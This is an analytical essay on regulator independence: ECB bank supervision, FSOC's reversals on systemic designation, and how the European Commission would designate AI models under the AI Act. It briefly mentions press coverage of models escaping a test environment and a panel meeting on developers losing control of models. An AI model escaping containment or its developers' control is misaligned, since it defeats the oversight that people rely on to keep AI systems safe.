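The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, and suggests that the Court might allow others with founding-era precedents. AI regulation has no such precedents, but these rulings do not affect the EU, where lawmakers can still protect a regulator's members from dismissal.

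### How the ECB decides which banks are "significant"

The ECB already does something close to designation. It directly supervises the euro area's "significant" banks and leaves the others to national authorities. Under the 2013 regulation, a bank is significant if its assets exceed €30 billion, or if they exceed 20% of its country's annual output and are at least €5 billion. The three most significant banks in each country normally qualify whatever their size.

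The regulation allows for judgment in both directions, as the AI Act does. The ECB can take over the supervision of a smaller bank when this is necessary to keep standards consistently high. It did so in 2019 with PNB Banka, a Latvian bank far below €30 billion, after Latvia's regulator asked it to. "Particular circumstances" can also keep a bank out of the class even though it is above a threshold.

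L-Bank, a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, tried to use this exception. Its assets were well above €30 billion, but it argued that its business carried little risk and that German supervisors could supervise the bank adequately. The ECB classified it as significant anyway. L-Bank sued and lost, first in the EU's General Court in 2017 and then in the Court of Justice in 2019.

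The exception applies only when classifying a bank as significant would be "inappropriate" in light of the regulation's aims. The courts read this as requiring L-Bank to show that national supervisors would achieve those aims better than the ECB, not just adequately. L-Bank's evidence of low risk therefore did not help.

The courts thus left the ECB very little room to be lenient with a bank above the threshold. This limit also protects the ECB from pressure. If a German politician asked an ECB official to spare L-Bank, the official could truthfully answer that the law did not permit it.

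L-Bank got what it wanted from EU lawmakers instead. In May 2019, the month of the final judgment, they adopted a directive that removed it and several other German development banks from the EU's system of bank supervision. Even if the exemption was a bad one, lawmakers voted on it and its text was public.

A developer above the AI Act's compute threshold is in a better position than L-Bank was, because evidence of low risk can count in its favour. The L-Bank judgments offer little guidance on the American model below the threshold. PNB Banka is the closer comparison, because there the ECB had to judge whether stepping in was necessary.

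When the ECB classifies a bank as significant, the bank gets a new supervisor, but most of the rules it has to follow stay the same. Designation under the AI Act brings new duties, so a developer has more reason to resist it than a bank does. AI designations may therefore be more contested than the ECB's record suggests.

### Do independent supervisors do better?

There is much less evidence on supervision than on inflation. In *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020) compiled a dataset of reforms to the independence of financial regulators and supervisors in 43 countries from 1999 to 2019. They combined it with bank-level data to see whether banks became sounder when supervisors became more independent.

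Addis Fortune's *The Measure of Financial Regulators' Independence* describes a study in which reforms that increased supervisors' independence went together with fewer non-performing loans (loans that borrowers have stopped repaying on time). Banks' costs also tended to fall relative to their income, and the study found no harm to profitability, which suggests that independent supervisors do not achieve this by burdening banks with costly rules.

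Sowerbutts (2025) presented a later version of the work. The model relates each bank's soundness to its country's independence score in the previous year, controlling for lasting differences between banks and between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. The measures of soundness are bad loans, how much a bank's returns fluctuate, and its Z-score, which indicates how large a fall in returns would wipe out the bank's capital. In the data, supervisory independence also increased more slowly and less steadily than central bank independence, which fits the pattern in the laws.

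The result is an association and, as with the inflation studies, does not establish cause. Governments often reform supervision after a banking crisis, when bad loans would fall anyway, and they tend to tighten capital rules at the same time. The model can control for a recovery that all countries share, but it has more trouble controlling for one that happens in a single country just after its reform.

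The dataset also records reforms, so it can miss a supervisor who has strong legal protection but privately gives in to pressure. The number of bad loans reflects everything supervisors do, from inspections to capital requirements, so a country could have fewer bad loans even if its supervisors were no better at deciding which firms belong in a special class. The study makes it more plausible that independence helps with decisions about firms, but I would not base a new institution on it alone.

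### What an AI authority could copy

European lawmakers could give the people who designate AI models long, non-renewable terms, a hearing before dismissal and a ban on taking instructions. These protections do not depend on anything specific to monetary policy. A treaty already bars commissioners from taking instructions from governments, so the biggest change would be to tenure. In the United States, Congress could still provide long terms, but after *Slaughter* the president could end them at any time.

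An AI authority could not fund itself with interest from a bond portfolio, but it could charge fees, as the ECB does for supervision. If only designated developers paid, the authority would earn more by designating more models, and developers could fairly question its motives. A compulsory fee on all providers of general-purpose models, set by a formula, would avoid this.

A central bank's narrow mandate is harder to copy for AI designation. In banking supervision, "significant" has a default threshold in euros, and the L-Bank case shows how much such a threshold helps officials who want to refuse a favour. For models below the compute threshold, the AI Act only lists criteria, without assigning them weights. Lawmakers could narrow this discretion by stating which test results normally lead to designation and requiring officials to explain publicly any decision that departs from that norm.

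Other protections are unique to central banks. The ECB's independence in monetary policy is written into treaties that can be changed only if every member state agrees, and the Fed can cite a tradition that began in 1791.

Investors also help protect central banks. When a government attacks its central bank, investors may sell the government's bonds and the country's currency within hours, and the government then has to pay more to borrow. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority in both cases, warned that doubt about the Fed's status could cause "turmoil in the U. S. and world economies". Nobody would sell government bonds because a minister had asked an official not to designate one AI model, though the developer's shares might rise if investors heard about it.

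## What happened when political appointees decided which firms were systemic?

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of presidential appointees under the Treasury Secretary, chooses which nonbank financial companies the Federal Reserve must supervise. The White House has changed party three times since the council first designated a company in 2013, so the council's record gives some idea of what happens to a designation power when the people who hold it change with the government.

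### Ten votes and one veto

The president nominates all ten voting members and the Senate confirms them, although acting officials can fill a vacant post in the meantime.

| Voting member | Main responsibility | Can the president dismiss this person at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary (chair) | Government finances | Yes |
| Comptroller of the Currency | National banks | Yes |
| Director, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Consumer lending | Yes, since a 2020 ruling |
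| Director, Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) | Mortgage finance | Yes, since a 2021 ruling |
| Chair, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities markets and funds | Almost certainly, since *Trump v. Slaughter* |
| Chair, Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Derivatives | Almost certainly, since *Slaughter* |
| Chair, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Bank deposits | Almost certainly, since *Slaughter* |
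| Chair, National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions | Almost certainly, since *Slaughter* |
| Independent member | Insurance expertise | Probably |
| Chair, Federal Reserve | Interest rates and large banks | No, only for cause |

Five more officials, three of them state regulators, take part without a vote.

A designation needs votes from two thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary, as the council notes in its latest proposal in the Federal Register (2026). With all ten seats filled, that means the Secretary and at least six others. The Secretary can therefore block a designation that the other nine members support. No other member, including the Fed chair, can do this alone, because blocking a designation without the Secretary takes four votes.

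A president can therefore stop all designations by instructing one cabinet member. President Trump did this in April 2017, when he told Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin to review the process and not to vote for any new designation until the review was finished, except in an emergency.

*Slaughter* hardly affects this veto, because presidents could always dismiss a Treasury Secretary. It matters more when a president wants a company designated. Designation needs only seven votes, and the president can now probably dismiss at least eight of the ten members. A president with a grudge against a company could replace reluctant members until seven supported designation, though the company could still go to court.

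Members who stayed on from an earlier administration used to make it harder for a president to control the council's decisions. In September 2017 the council voted six to three to release the insurer AIG from its designation. President Obama had appointed all three opponents, who ran the FDIC, the CFPB and the FHFA. A president today could probably dismiss all three before the vote. But Janet Yellen, whom Obama had appointed to lead the Fed, voted to release AIG, so members did not simply vote according to who had appointed them.

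### The record

The council designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm. None is still designated. The council released GE Capital in 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, and a court struck down MetLife's designation in 2016. The council has not designated a company for over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

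### Guidance that changes with the president

By law, the council may designate a company if its financial distress or its activities "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". Congress did not define such a threat. The council explains how it reads the phrase, and how it will choose companies, in guidance that it can rewrite.

Under its 2012 guidance, the council first screened for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt, and then used its judgment. In 2019, under Treasury Secretary Mnuchin, it dropped the thresholds and promised to meet several conditions before designating any company. In 2023, under Yellen, it withdrew those promises. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) wrote that the change could make new designations easier and in several respects restored the 2012 approach.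 On 25 March 2026, under Scott Bessent, the council proposed to restore most of what it had adopted in 2019.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Obama | Trump | Biden | Trump |
| Try to regulate the risky activity first | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weigh costs and benefits before designating | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely the company is to get into distress | No | Yes | No | Yes |
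| What counts as a threat | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

In 2019 the council also bound itself to consult the public before changing its guidance. This has slowed the reversals but not stopped them. Yellen's council proposed its own guidance in April 2023 and adopted it that November.

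### The 2026 proposal

Under the activities-first approach, the council looks for risky practices across a market and asks existing regulators to deal with them. Suppose many funds let investors withdraw money at any time but hold assets that take weeks to sell. The council would ask the SEC to tighten the rules for all such funds, and would consider designating the largest one only if that failed. This treats competitors alike and stops the risky business from moving to a firm that escaped designation. But the council's recommendations do not bind the regulators, and the council expects most of its early work to be informal and out of public view.

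The council would then designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. The costs include the company's own expenses, any harm to its ability to innovate, and more expensive credit for its customers. The main benefit, a lower chance of a crisis, is very hard to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion and that designation would halve the chance of it. If that chance is 1% a year, designation saves $2.5 billion a year on average. If it is 0.1%, the saving is $250 million. If designation costs $1 billion a year, the council should designate the company when the chance is 1% but not when it is 0.1%, and nobody can say with much confidence which figure is right.

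The council says it would not require proof that distress is likely and would consider benefits it cannot quantify. This keeps the test from ruling out every designation, but a council that favours designation and one that opposes it could both apply the test honestly and reach the result they prefer.

The "off-ramp" is a chance to avoid designation. After a preliminary evaluation, the council would tell the company or its regulators how they could reduce the threat, and it generally expects them to deal with material risks within 180 days. If the company becomes safer, the public benefits without the burden of Fed supervision. But the council loses half a year if the company does only part of what it was asked to do.

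In the most unusual change, the council would consider whether existing regulation imposes "undue burdens that could constrain economic growth", and would treat such burdens as a possible risk to financial stability. A Treasury Secretary who wanted to spare a company for the sake of growth would no longer have to go outside the criteria.

In *Comment to FSOC*, Public Citizen and two other campaign groups objected that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms. That is partly its purpose. Treasury staff told members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council that it was meant to set the bar "very high", according to the council's minutes of 25 March 2026. The council says the main economic cost would be delay, since it might spend time on other measures when designation would have worked better.

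The council does not appear to have finalized the proposal by early December, so the 2023 guidance formally remains in force even though the council wants to replace it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the 15 July meeting reported that members had heard a summary of the public comments and would keep working on the text. On 29 September they approved a budget and some minutes but did not vote on the guidance, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

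### Did political membership cause the reversals?

The timing suggests that politics influenced the council's guidance. The presidency changed party in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and each time the council later rewrote its guidance in the direction the new administration preferred. But three cases are not many, and other explanations are possible.

One explanation for the releases is that the companies became less dangerous. GE Capital more than halved its assets, and the Obama-era council released it. AIG had also shrunk by the time it was released. This explains those two releases, but not why the council kept changing its method. Nor does it explain the release of Prudential, which was larger then than when the council designated it.

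The MetLife ruling better explains part of the 2019 guidance. The judge objected, among other things, that the council had ignored the cost of designation, and the council then promised to weigh costs. But Yellen's council withdrew that promise in 2023, while the ruling still stood, so the ruling cannot explain the withdrawal.

Regulators may also have learned from experience. The law firm Davis Polk (2020) wrote that the 2019 guidance reflected lessons from "ultimately fruitless" attempts to designate companies. Some of this learning began before the change of government, when the council adopted procedures in 2015 for telling companies earlier that they were under review. The strongest support for this explanation comes from the Financial Stability Board, which American elections do not control. It suspended its own list of systemic insurers and in 2022 replaced it with a framework covering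 risky activities across the industry. The United States has a lot of influence on the Board, but so do other countries, and the Board did not change course again when the United States did in 2023.

According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's minutes of 3 November 2023, Yellen also cited new events as reasons to stay vigilant, namely the financial stress of the pandemic and the sudden failures of regional banks. But the banks were already under federal supervision, so their failures offer little guidance on how to designate nonbanks.

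Learning from experience is the weakest explanation for the 2026 proposal. The council never designated a company under the 2023 guidance, so it had no results to learn from. Bessent pointed to the four early designations, but Yellen's council had known about those too.

The court case and experience probably account for much of the move from the 2012 guidance to the 2019 guidance, but the council's political membership better explains the two reversals since then. This does not mean that anyone pressured the members, because a president who appoints people with firm views does not need to pressure them. Yellen had signed a public letter against the 2019 guidance before becoming Treasury Secretary. Jonathan Gould, the current Comptroller of the Currency, had helped MetLife during its designation in 2014, and told the council in March 2026 that the government's conduct was among the worst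 abuses of power he had seen in his career.

### What a unanimous vote shows

The council voted unanimously to adopt a cost-benefit test in 2019, as Sullivan & Cromwell reported at the time. It voted unanimously to drop the test in 2023, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2023). In 2026 it unanimously approved a proposal to bring the test back. Unless circumstances changed a great deal between the votes, at least one of them must have been a mistake.

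A unanimous vote is impressive when the voters might easily have disagreed. If nine members each had an even chance of supporting a proposal and decided independently, all nine would support it only once in 512 times. If a president had chosen all nine because they already agreed with it, they would support it every time, and their votes would reflect only what the president wanted. FSOC is somewhere in between, but judging by the minutes, it seems closer to the second case. Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, was the only voting member at the March 2026 meeting who had also attended in November 2023.

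The members had different reasons. Travis Hill of the FDIC doubted that rules written for large banks would work for other businesses. Paul Atkins of the SEC thought the proposal could not go far enough, because he believed Congress should never have created the power. Members may have disagreed more in private. In 2023 Rostin Behnam, the derivatives regulator's chair, spoke of "vigorous debate among Council members" before that year's unanimous vote (Behnam, 2023, *Remarks of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the FSOC Approval*).

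Powell's votes are harder to explain. He attended all three meetings, so he supported the 2019 guidance, its replacement and the proposal to undo the replacement, although he had more protection from dismissal than anyone else on the council. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that each version was lawful and that there was little point in resisting a Treasury Secretary who could veto any designation. In March 2026 he said that a very high bar was appropriate and consistent with the statute. Whatever his reasons, having one well-protected member among ten did not make the guidance more stable.

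### The case for a political council

Designating an insurer may raise the price of its policies for millions of people, but leaving it alone may mean that taxpayers pay for a rescue. There is a good argument that whoever makes this choice should answer to voters, and the chair's veto makes the responsibility clear. No company can be designated without the Treasury Secretary's vote, so the president cannot blame a designation on unelected officials.

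Changing the guidance is also a much more legitimate form of political control than a private call on behalf of one firm. Each change applied to every company, and the council published it and invited comments. But the people who write the general criteria also decide the individual cases, so they can tighten the criteria in public and still quietly decline to act on a company that meets them.

The other defence is that no single regulator can see the whole financial system. In March 2026 Treasury staff briefed the council on private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Some of the funds register with the SEC, banks lend to them, and life insurers invest in them. A problem at firms overseen by one regulator could therefore harm firms overseen by another. The council's office and its insurance member's office have a combined budget of only about $9.3 million for 2027,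 so the council relies heavily on its members' agencies for expertise. Lise Kruse, a non-voting member who regulates banks in North Dakota, told the meeting that state regulators also know individual companies well.

Pooling this knowledge is valuable, but it does not require giving the Treasury Secretary a veto. The regulators could share their information with an independent body that makes the decision, or they could vote themselves without the chair having a veto. The two-thirds rule would still protect companies from a hasty majority.

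### Waiting for the next election

A company that expects the government to change may find it cheaper to wait than to become safer. Suppose designation would cost a company $200 million a year for ten years, and the company could avoid it by selling its riskiest business at a cost of $1.5 billion. If it expects the designation to last, it will sell, because staying designated would cost $2 billion. But if an election in two years has an even chance of bringing in a council that would release it, the expected cost falls to $1.2 billion and the company keeps the business. If a lawsuit or an off-ramp also delays the designation by a year, the expected cost falls to $1 billion.

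GE Capital sold most of its businesses, partly for commercial reasons, and lost its systemic designation under the same administration that had imposed it. MetLife sued and won. The government's appeal was still pending when Trump took office, and his administration dropped it in January 2018. Companies designated in the future may therefore sue in the hope that a new administration will stop defending the designation.

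Rewriting the guidance also takes time the council could spend designating companies. The council finished the 2019 version about 13 months before Trump left office, and the 2023 version about 14 months before Biden did. A careful designation can easily take that long. Yellen's council made it easier to designate companies and then designated none, so a company could have benefited from waiting even under an administration that supported the designation power.

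A lenient council weakens the threat but does not remove it, since a stricter one may follow, and some firms may stay cautious for that reason. But they cannot tell which criteria the next council will use, and the council's 2026 proposal lists this uncertainty among the costs of changing its approach.

AI developers would not have to wait as long as MetLife did. An insurer will normally still be in business after the next election, so a later council can designate it. But a leading AI model may be out of date within a year, so a developer that delayed designation until after an election might already have replaced the model.

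## How does the European Commission decide, and where can pressure enter?

The European Commission has 27 members, one from each EU country, who decide jointly as a "college". Any member can hold up a designation before it reaches a vote, though none has a formal veto like the one the US Treasury Secretary holds on the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Some members have responsibilities, such as trade, that would give them a reason to hold up a designation.

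### Independent officials with political jobs

*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), which contains the European Commission's rules of procedure, repeats the EU treaties' rule that commissioners may "neither seek nor take instructions from any government". This covers the US government as well as those of member states such as France. The member states have also promised in the treaties not to try to influence commissioners, and no government can recall the commissioner it nominated. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but only by a two-thirds majority. The Commission's president can make an individual commissioner resign.

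These protections have held against powerful governments. In February 2019 the Commission blocked the merger of train makers Siemens and Alstom, although the German and French governments had pushed hard for it.

But the same 27 commissioners also propose EU laws, negotiate trade agreements and promote European industry. The treaty ban concerns orders from outside, so if an American president threatened tariffs on European cars over an AI designation, the trade commissioner could still raise the threat in the college as an ordinary objection, because tariffs are part of that commissioner's job. The rules of procedure also provide for a Group for External Coordination, which has to keep the Commission's external and internal work consistent.

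Commissioners also serve five-year terms that their governments can help them renew, so a commissioner who hopes for a second term has a reason to keep the home government happy. Members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board don't have this incentive because they can serve only one term.

### From the AI Office to the college

The AI Office is part of the Commission's technology department, which answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. It has no legal personality and no governing board of its own. Besides enforcement, it is also responsible for promoting AI in Europe. Its staff covered both their enforcement and their innovation work when they briefed an advisory body in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Officials with both tasks may hesitate over a designation that could delay a popular model's European release, even if nobody pressures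 them directly.

They would probably also know what their commissioner thought. Under the current Commission, commissioners regularly take stock with the departments they manage, according to Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules*.

If the AI Office concludes that the American model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations meets the criteria, the draft decision to designate it would follow the European Commission's general rules of procedure. The Commission's July 2026 regulation on AI Act proceedings would not apply, because it covers model evaluations and fines but not designation.

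Virkkunen and any commissioner who shares responsibility for the draft would have to agree to it first. The Legal Service and the other departments consulted must then give positive opinions before the usual written procedure can begin, although their silence can count as consent. If the trade department is consulted, it can block the draft at this stage by objecting. A reluctant department can also cite legal doubts as a respectable reason to wait, and a law this new raises many. In October, for example, Euronews reported on whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

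In the written procedure, the draft goes to all 27 commissioners and becomes a decision if nobody stops it within a set period, normally at least five working days. Any commissioner can ask for a suspension but must give reasons. The Secretary-General, the Commission's most senior official, has to grant the request even if the reasons are weak. The procedure can restart once the commissioner withdraws the request.

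For decisions about member states' economic and budgetary policies, a commissioner who wants a suspension must base the request on "an impartial and objective assessment" of the draft, and the European Commission's president can refuse it. These stricter rules do not apply to decisions about AI models.

If the commissioner will not back down, the president can put the draft on the agenda of a college meeting. The commissioners' chiefs of staff discuss it beforehand, and if they agree, the college may adopt it without debate. Otherwise the commissioners can vote. The draft needs 14 votes in favour, however many commissioners attend, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The meetings are confidential and the details of any vote go into classified minutes, so the public would not normally learn who opposed the designation.

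| Stage | Who can hold up the draft | How it can move forward |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The technology commissioner, or one who shares responsibility | That commissioner agrees |
| Consultation | The Legal Service or another consulted department | The department gives way, or the draft goes to a college meeting |
| Written procedure | Any commissioner | The commissioner gives way, or the draft goes to a college meeting |
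| College meeting | The president, who sets the agenda, or any 14 commissioners | The president schedules it and 14 commissioners support it |

A lone commissioner can delay a designation but cannot defeat it if the president wants it. In September 2025 the trade commissioner reportedly held up a large fine on Google, though only for a few days. Delay does more harm here than in most of the Commission's work, because AI models age so quickly. If the president does not want a designation, the president may be able to block it by keeping it off the agenda.

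Other commissioners can also make the Commission stricter. In 2014 the competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, dropped a planned settlement with Google after complainants and several fellow commissioners objected that it was too lenient. Joint decisions protect companies and the public from one commissioner's bad judgment, but they also let in considerations unrelated to the criteria.

### Could one official sign the decision?

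The Commission can let a single commissioner or a senior official adopt decisions on its behalf, but only for "management or administrative acts of a routine and recurring nature". A standard request for information might qualify, but the first designation of a model below the compute threshold almost certainly would not.

The EU's Court of Justice has made a similar distinction in competition law. In 1986 it allowed a single commissioner to order an inspection of a company, but in 1994 it held that only the full college of commissioners could adopt a decision finding that companies had run a cartel. Designation is closer to the cartel decision because it places lasting duties on a named company.

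Delegating the decision to a commissioner would not insulate it from politics. Before using a delegated power, a commissioner must consider whether "a political assessment" calls for sending the case to the college, and must consult the president if in doubt. The Commission records general delegations in a register on its intranet, so outsiders cannot easily check whether Virkkunen has one for AI Act decisions.

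### Sixty outside experts

The scientific panel lets people outside the Commission start the designation process. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* that it had appointed 60 experts to the panel, the most the rules allow.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it chooses the members of its scientific panel. It issues a public call and aims to appoint between one and three nationals of each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. At least four fifths of the panel must come from those countries. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 members, of whom 11 are nationals of other countries, one fewer than the maximum. These 11 include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, chairs the panel,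 and most members work in universities.

Members of the scientific panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to declare their jobs, consultancies and advisory posts in the field over the past five years, along with any research support they or their institutions had received. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints.

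These rules leave gaps. An expert who left an AI company shortly before applying could join the panel after declaring the job. The ban covers the expert's own contracts, so it does not clearly exclude someone whose employer tests models for a developer. But few people know how to test the most advanced models, and a stricter rule might exclude many of them.

The panel has less protection from the Commission than from companies. The Commission appoints its members for only two years, decides whether to renew them, and can dismiss those it considers "no longer capable of contributing effectively". The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it.

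This dependence probably matters less than it would for full-time officials. A professor who loses a seat on the panel still has a university job, and may care more about the respect of other researchers than about reappointment. Alesina and Tabellini rely on the same motive in their theoretical case for giving technical tasks to bureaucrats.

### What happens after a qualified alert?

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and include any other information the panel considers relevant.

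The panel needs only a reasonable suspicion to issue an alert, but a majority of all its members, currently 31 of 60, must support it. If only 40 voted, more than three quarters of them would have to agree. The panel can make this easier by adopting a rule that treats silence as consent.

The experts may find it harder to get evidence than votes. They can use published test results and anything else they gather themselves, but they cannot demand a company's internal data. If a third of the panel agrees, they can ask the Commission to demand it for certain tasks. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

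The European Commission gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to evaluate it and decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand changes from the company. The Office can extend this time by asking the panel for more information. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. If it decides not to act, it must close the alert.

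Neither the AI Office nor the college has to designate the model or even put designation to a vote. The two-week limit applies to the decision on whether to investigate, and the decision on designation has no deadline. The AI Office must tell the panel why when it refuses to request information for it, but the regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert.

The regulation also doesn't clearly require anyone to publish the alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but it is unclear whether an alert counts as either. Even if it does, the secretariat could withhold anything that would disclose business secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". During trade talks, the Commission could read that last exception broadly.

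Suppose 31 experts warned the AI Office on 1 March that the American model was as capable as models above the compute threshold. The office could close the alert by 15 March without telling the public about it. The experts have signed confidentiality declarations, so they could not freely complain. Hiding the alert would still be risky for the Commission, because dozens of well-connected researchers would know about it.

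The Commission had not announced any alert from the panel by early December 2026. The panel has instead worked closely with the AI Office. It held a special meeting in October on incidents in which developers lost control of models, and then contributed questions to the office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. An alert might have added little there, since the Commission was already investigating. An alert would be more useful for a model that officials had overlooked or preferred not to examine.

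### The Commission's record under the Digital Markets Act

The Commission has used its judgment to depart from numeric thresholds before. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), it designates large companies as "gatekeepers" for particular services, such as a search engine or an app store. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is big enough and the service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. The company can argue that it is an exception, and the Commission can designate a company that doesn't meet the thresholds.

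In April 2024 the Commission used this second power on iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets. iPadOS had eleven times as many business users as the threshold required but slightly too few ordinary users, though the Commission expected that number to rise. It also found that Apple's wider range of products discouraged people from switching to other tablets, and that app developers could not realistically ignore iPad owners.

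The Commission has spared services above the thresholds much more often.

| Date | Services above the thresholds that the Commission spared |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's web browser |
| February 2024 | Apple's iMessage; Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service |
| May 2024 | The advertising services of X and TikTok |
| October 2024 | The social network X |
| February 2026 | Apple's maps and advertising services |

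Most of these decisions fit a single test of whether businesses depend on the service to reach their customers. Bing and Edge have tens of millions of European users, but Google's search engine and browser are so much bigger that few businesses depend on Microsoft's. App developers have no comparable substitute for the iPad. The Commission also rejected some companies' arguments. It designated TikTok in 2023 although its owner, ByteDance, called it a challenger to established platforms, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2024.

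iMessage is harder to reconcile with iPadOS. Apple's range of products keeps people on iMessage much as it keeps them on the iPad, yet the Commission treated this as a reason to designate only iPadOS. The best explanation is that businesses rarely use iMessage to reach customers, whereas every iPad app developer has to go through Apple. That is a sensible distinction, but it also shows how much the result depends on which facts officials emphasise.

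The reasons therefore look fairly consistent, and they do not simply follow nationality or political influence. The Commission spared American companies and a Korean one, and in May 2024 it designated Booking, which is based in Amsterdam. But this comparison covers only cases the Commission opened, so it would miss any service just below the thresholds that officials quietly decided not to investigate.

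iPadOS was also an easy case. Apple was already a gatekeeper for the iPhone's operating system, which is very similar, so it knew the rules and had less to lose than a newcomer would. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into two more services below the thresholds, the cloud computing businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, and aimed to finish them in about a year. The thresholds suit cloud computing badly. Millions of people may use a bank's app that runs on Amazon's servers without counting as Amazon's users. But Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services, so these cases also say little about how the Commission would treat a company with no previous duties.

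The DMA leaves the Commission less room for inaction than the AI Act does. The Commission "shall" designate a company that meets the DMA's general conditions, even if the company falls below the numerical thresholds, whereas it "may" designate an AI model. Under the DMA, three or more member states can also ask the Commission to investigate a company. The Commission then has four months to examine whether there are grounds to investigate, and must publish the result. The AI Act's scientific panel cannot force the Commission to give such a public answer.

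### Should a separate agency take over?

The idea of taking such decisions away from the college dates back to at least the 1990s, when the German government pressed for an independent European cartel office because it thought politics influenced the Commission's merger decisions. Researchers later revived the idea for digital rules. In 2021 Julian Jaursch, then at a Berlin think tank, proposed a European agency to supervise online platforms. A year later Ilaria Buri of the University of Amsterdam warned that the Commission's many policy goals could conflict with impartial enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content and platform risks.

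The European Parliament wanted something similar for AI, and in June 2023 it voted for an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The office would mainly have advised and coordinated national authorities, which would have done most of the enforcement. In the final negotiations, lawmakers placed the AI Office inside the Commission and gave the Commission the job of enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The office therefore has much stronger powers than the Parliament proposed, but without the separation from politics that the Parliament wanted.

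An agency with its own board would remove most of the stages in the table above. The trade commissioner could still argue publicly against a designation but could not suspend it. The agency also wouldn't propose laws or negotiate trade agreements, so people would have less reason to suspect it of sparing a company in exchange for something else.

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that only a political executive is powerful enough to confront companies worth trillions of dollars. When the Commission fines Google, 27 commissioners share responsibility, and most of them are experienced politicians. The head of a small agency could find it much harder to withstand pressure from a hostile American president or an angry head of government. The Commission can also propose tariffs in response if another country retaliates, which an agency could not do.

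The Siemens–Alstom decision supports the view that the Commission's political weight helps it resist pressure from European governments. But that weight comes from its many responsibilities, and each of them gives outsiders something to threaten. It is useful when the college of commissioners wants to act, but not when a commissioner with other priorities has suspended the decision and the president would prefer not to force a vote.

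A new agency would also not automatically have enough staff or expertise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission already faced criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of its AI Act enforcement. Moving the AI Office's specialists to a new body could disrupt enforcement just as it was beginning. EU law also limits how much discretion lawmakers can give an agency.

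The Commission could fix part of the problem without creating an agency. If it extended its stricter rule on suspensions to AI designations, a commissioner would need an objective criticism of the draft to stop it, and fear of tariffs would not be enough. The president would still decide which objections were good enough, so this would help only under a president who wanted designations to follow the criteria. The Commission could make this change by amending its own rules of procedure, whereas creating an agency would take a new EU law, which the Commission would normally have to propose.

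## Has American pressure changed European digital enforcement?

In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner held up a large fine on Google for four days, after an American official suggested a delay. This is the clearest public evidence that American pressure has affected a European decision about a technology company. The Commission has since fined X and fined Google again, and the Trump administration has answered each fine with threats. It is much harder to tell whether the threats have made fines smaller or kept the Commission from opening cases.

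### How Section 301 works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government impose tariffs or other penalties on a country whose practices it finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory, if they also burden American commerce. The US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, can start an investigation with or without a petition from a company. The Trade Representative must ask the foreign government for consultations and invite public comments, and usually holds a hearing. A committee of officials from several departments makes recommendations, and the Trade Representative then decides, normally within a year.

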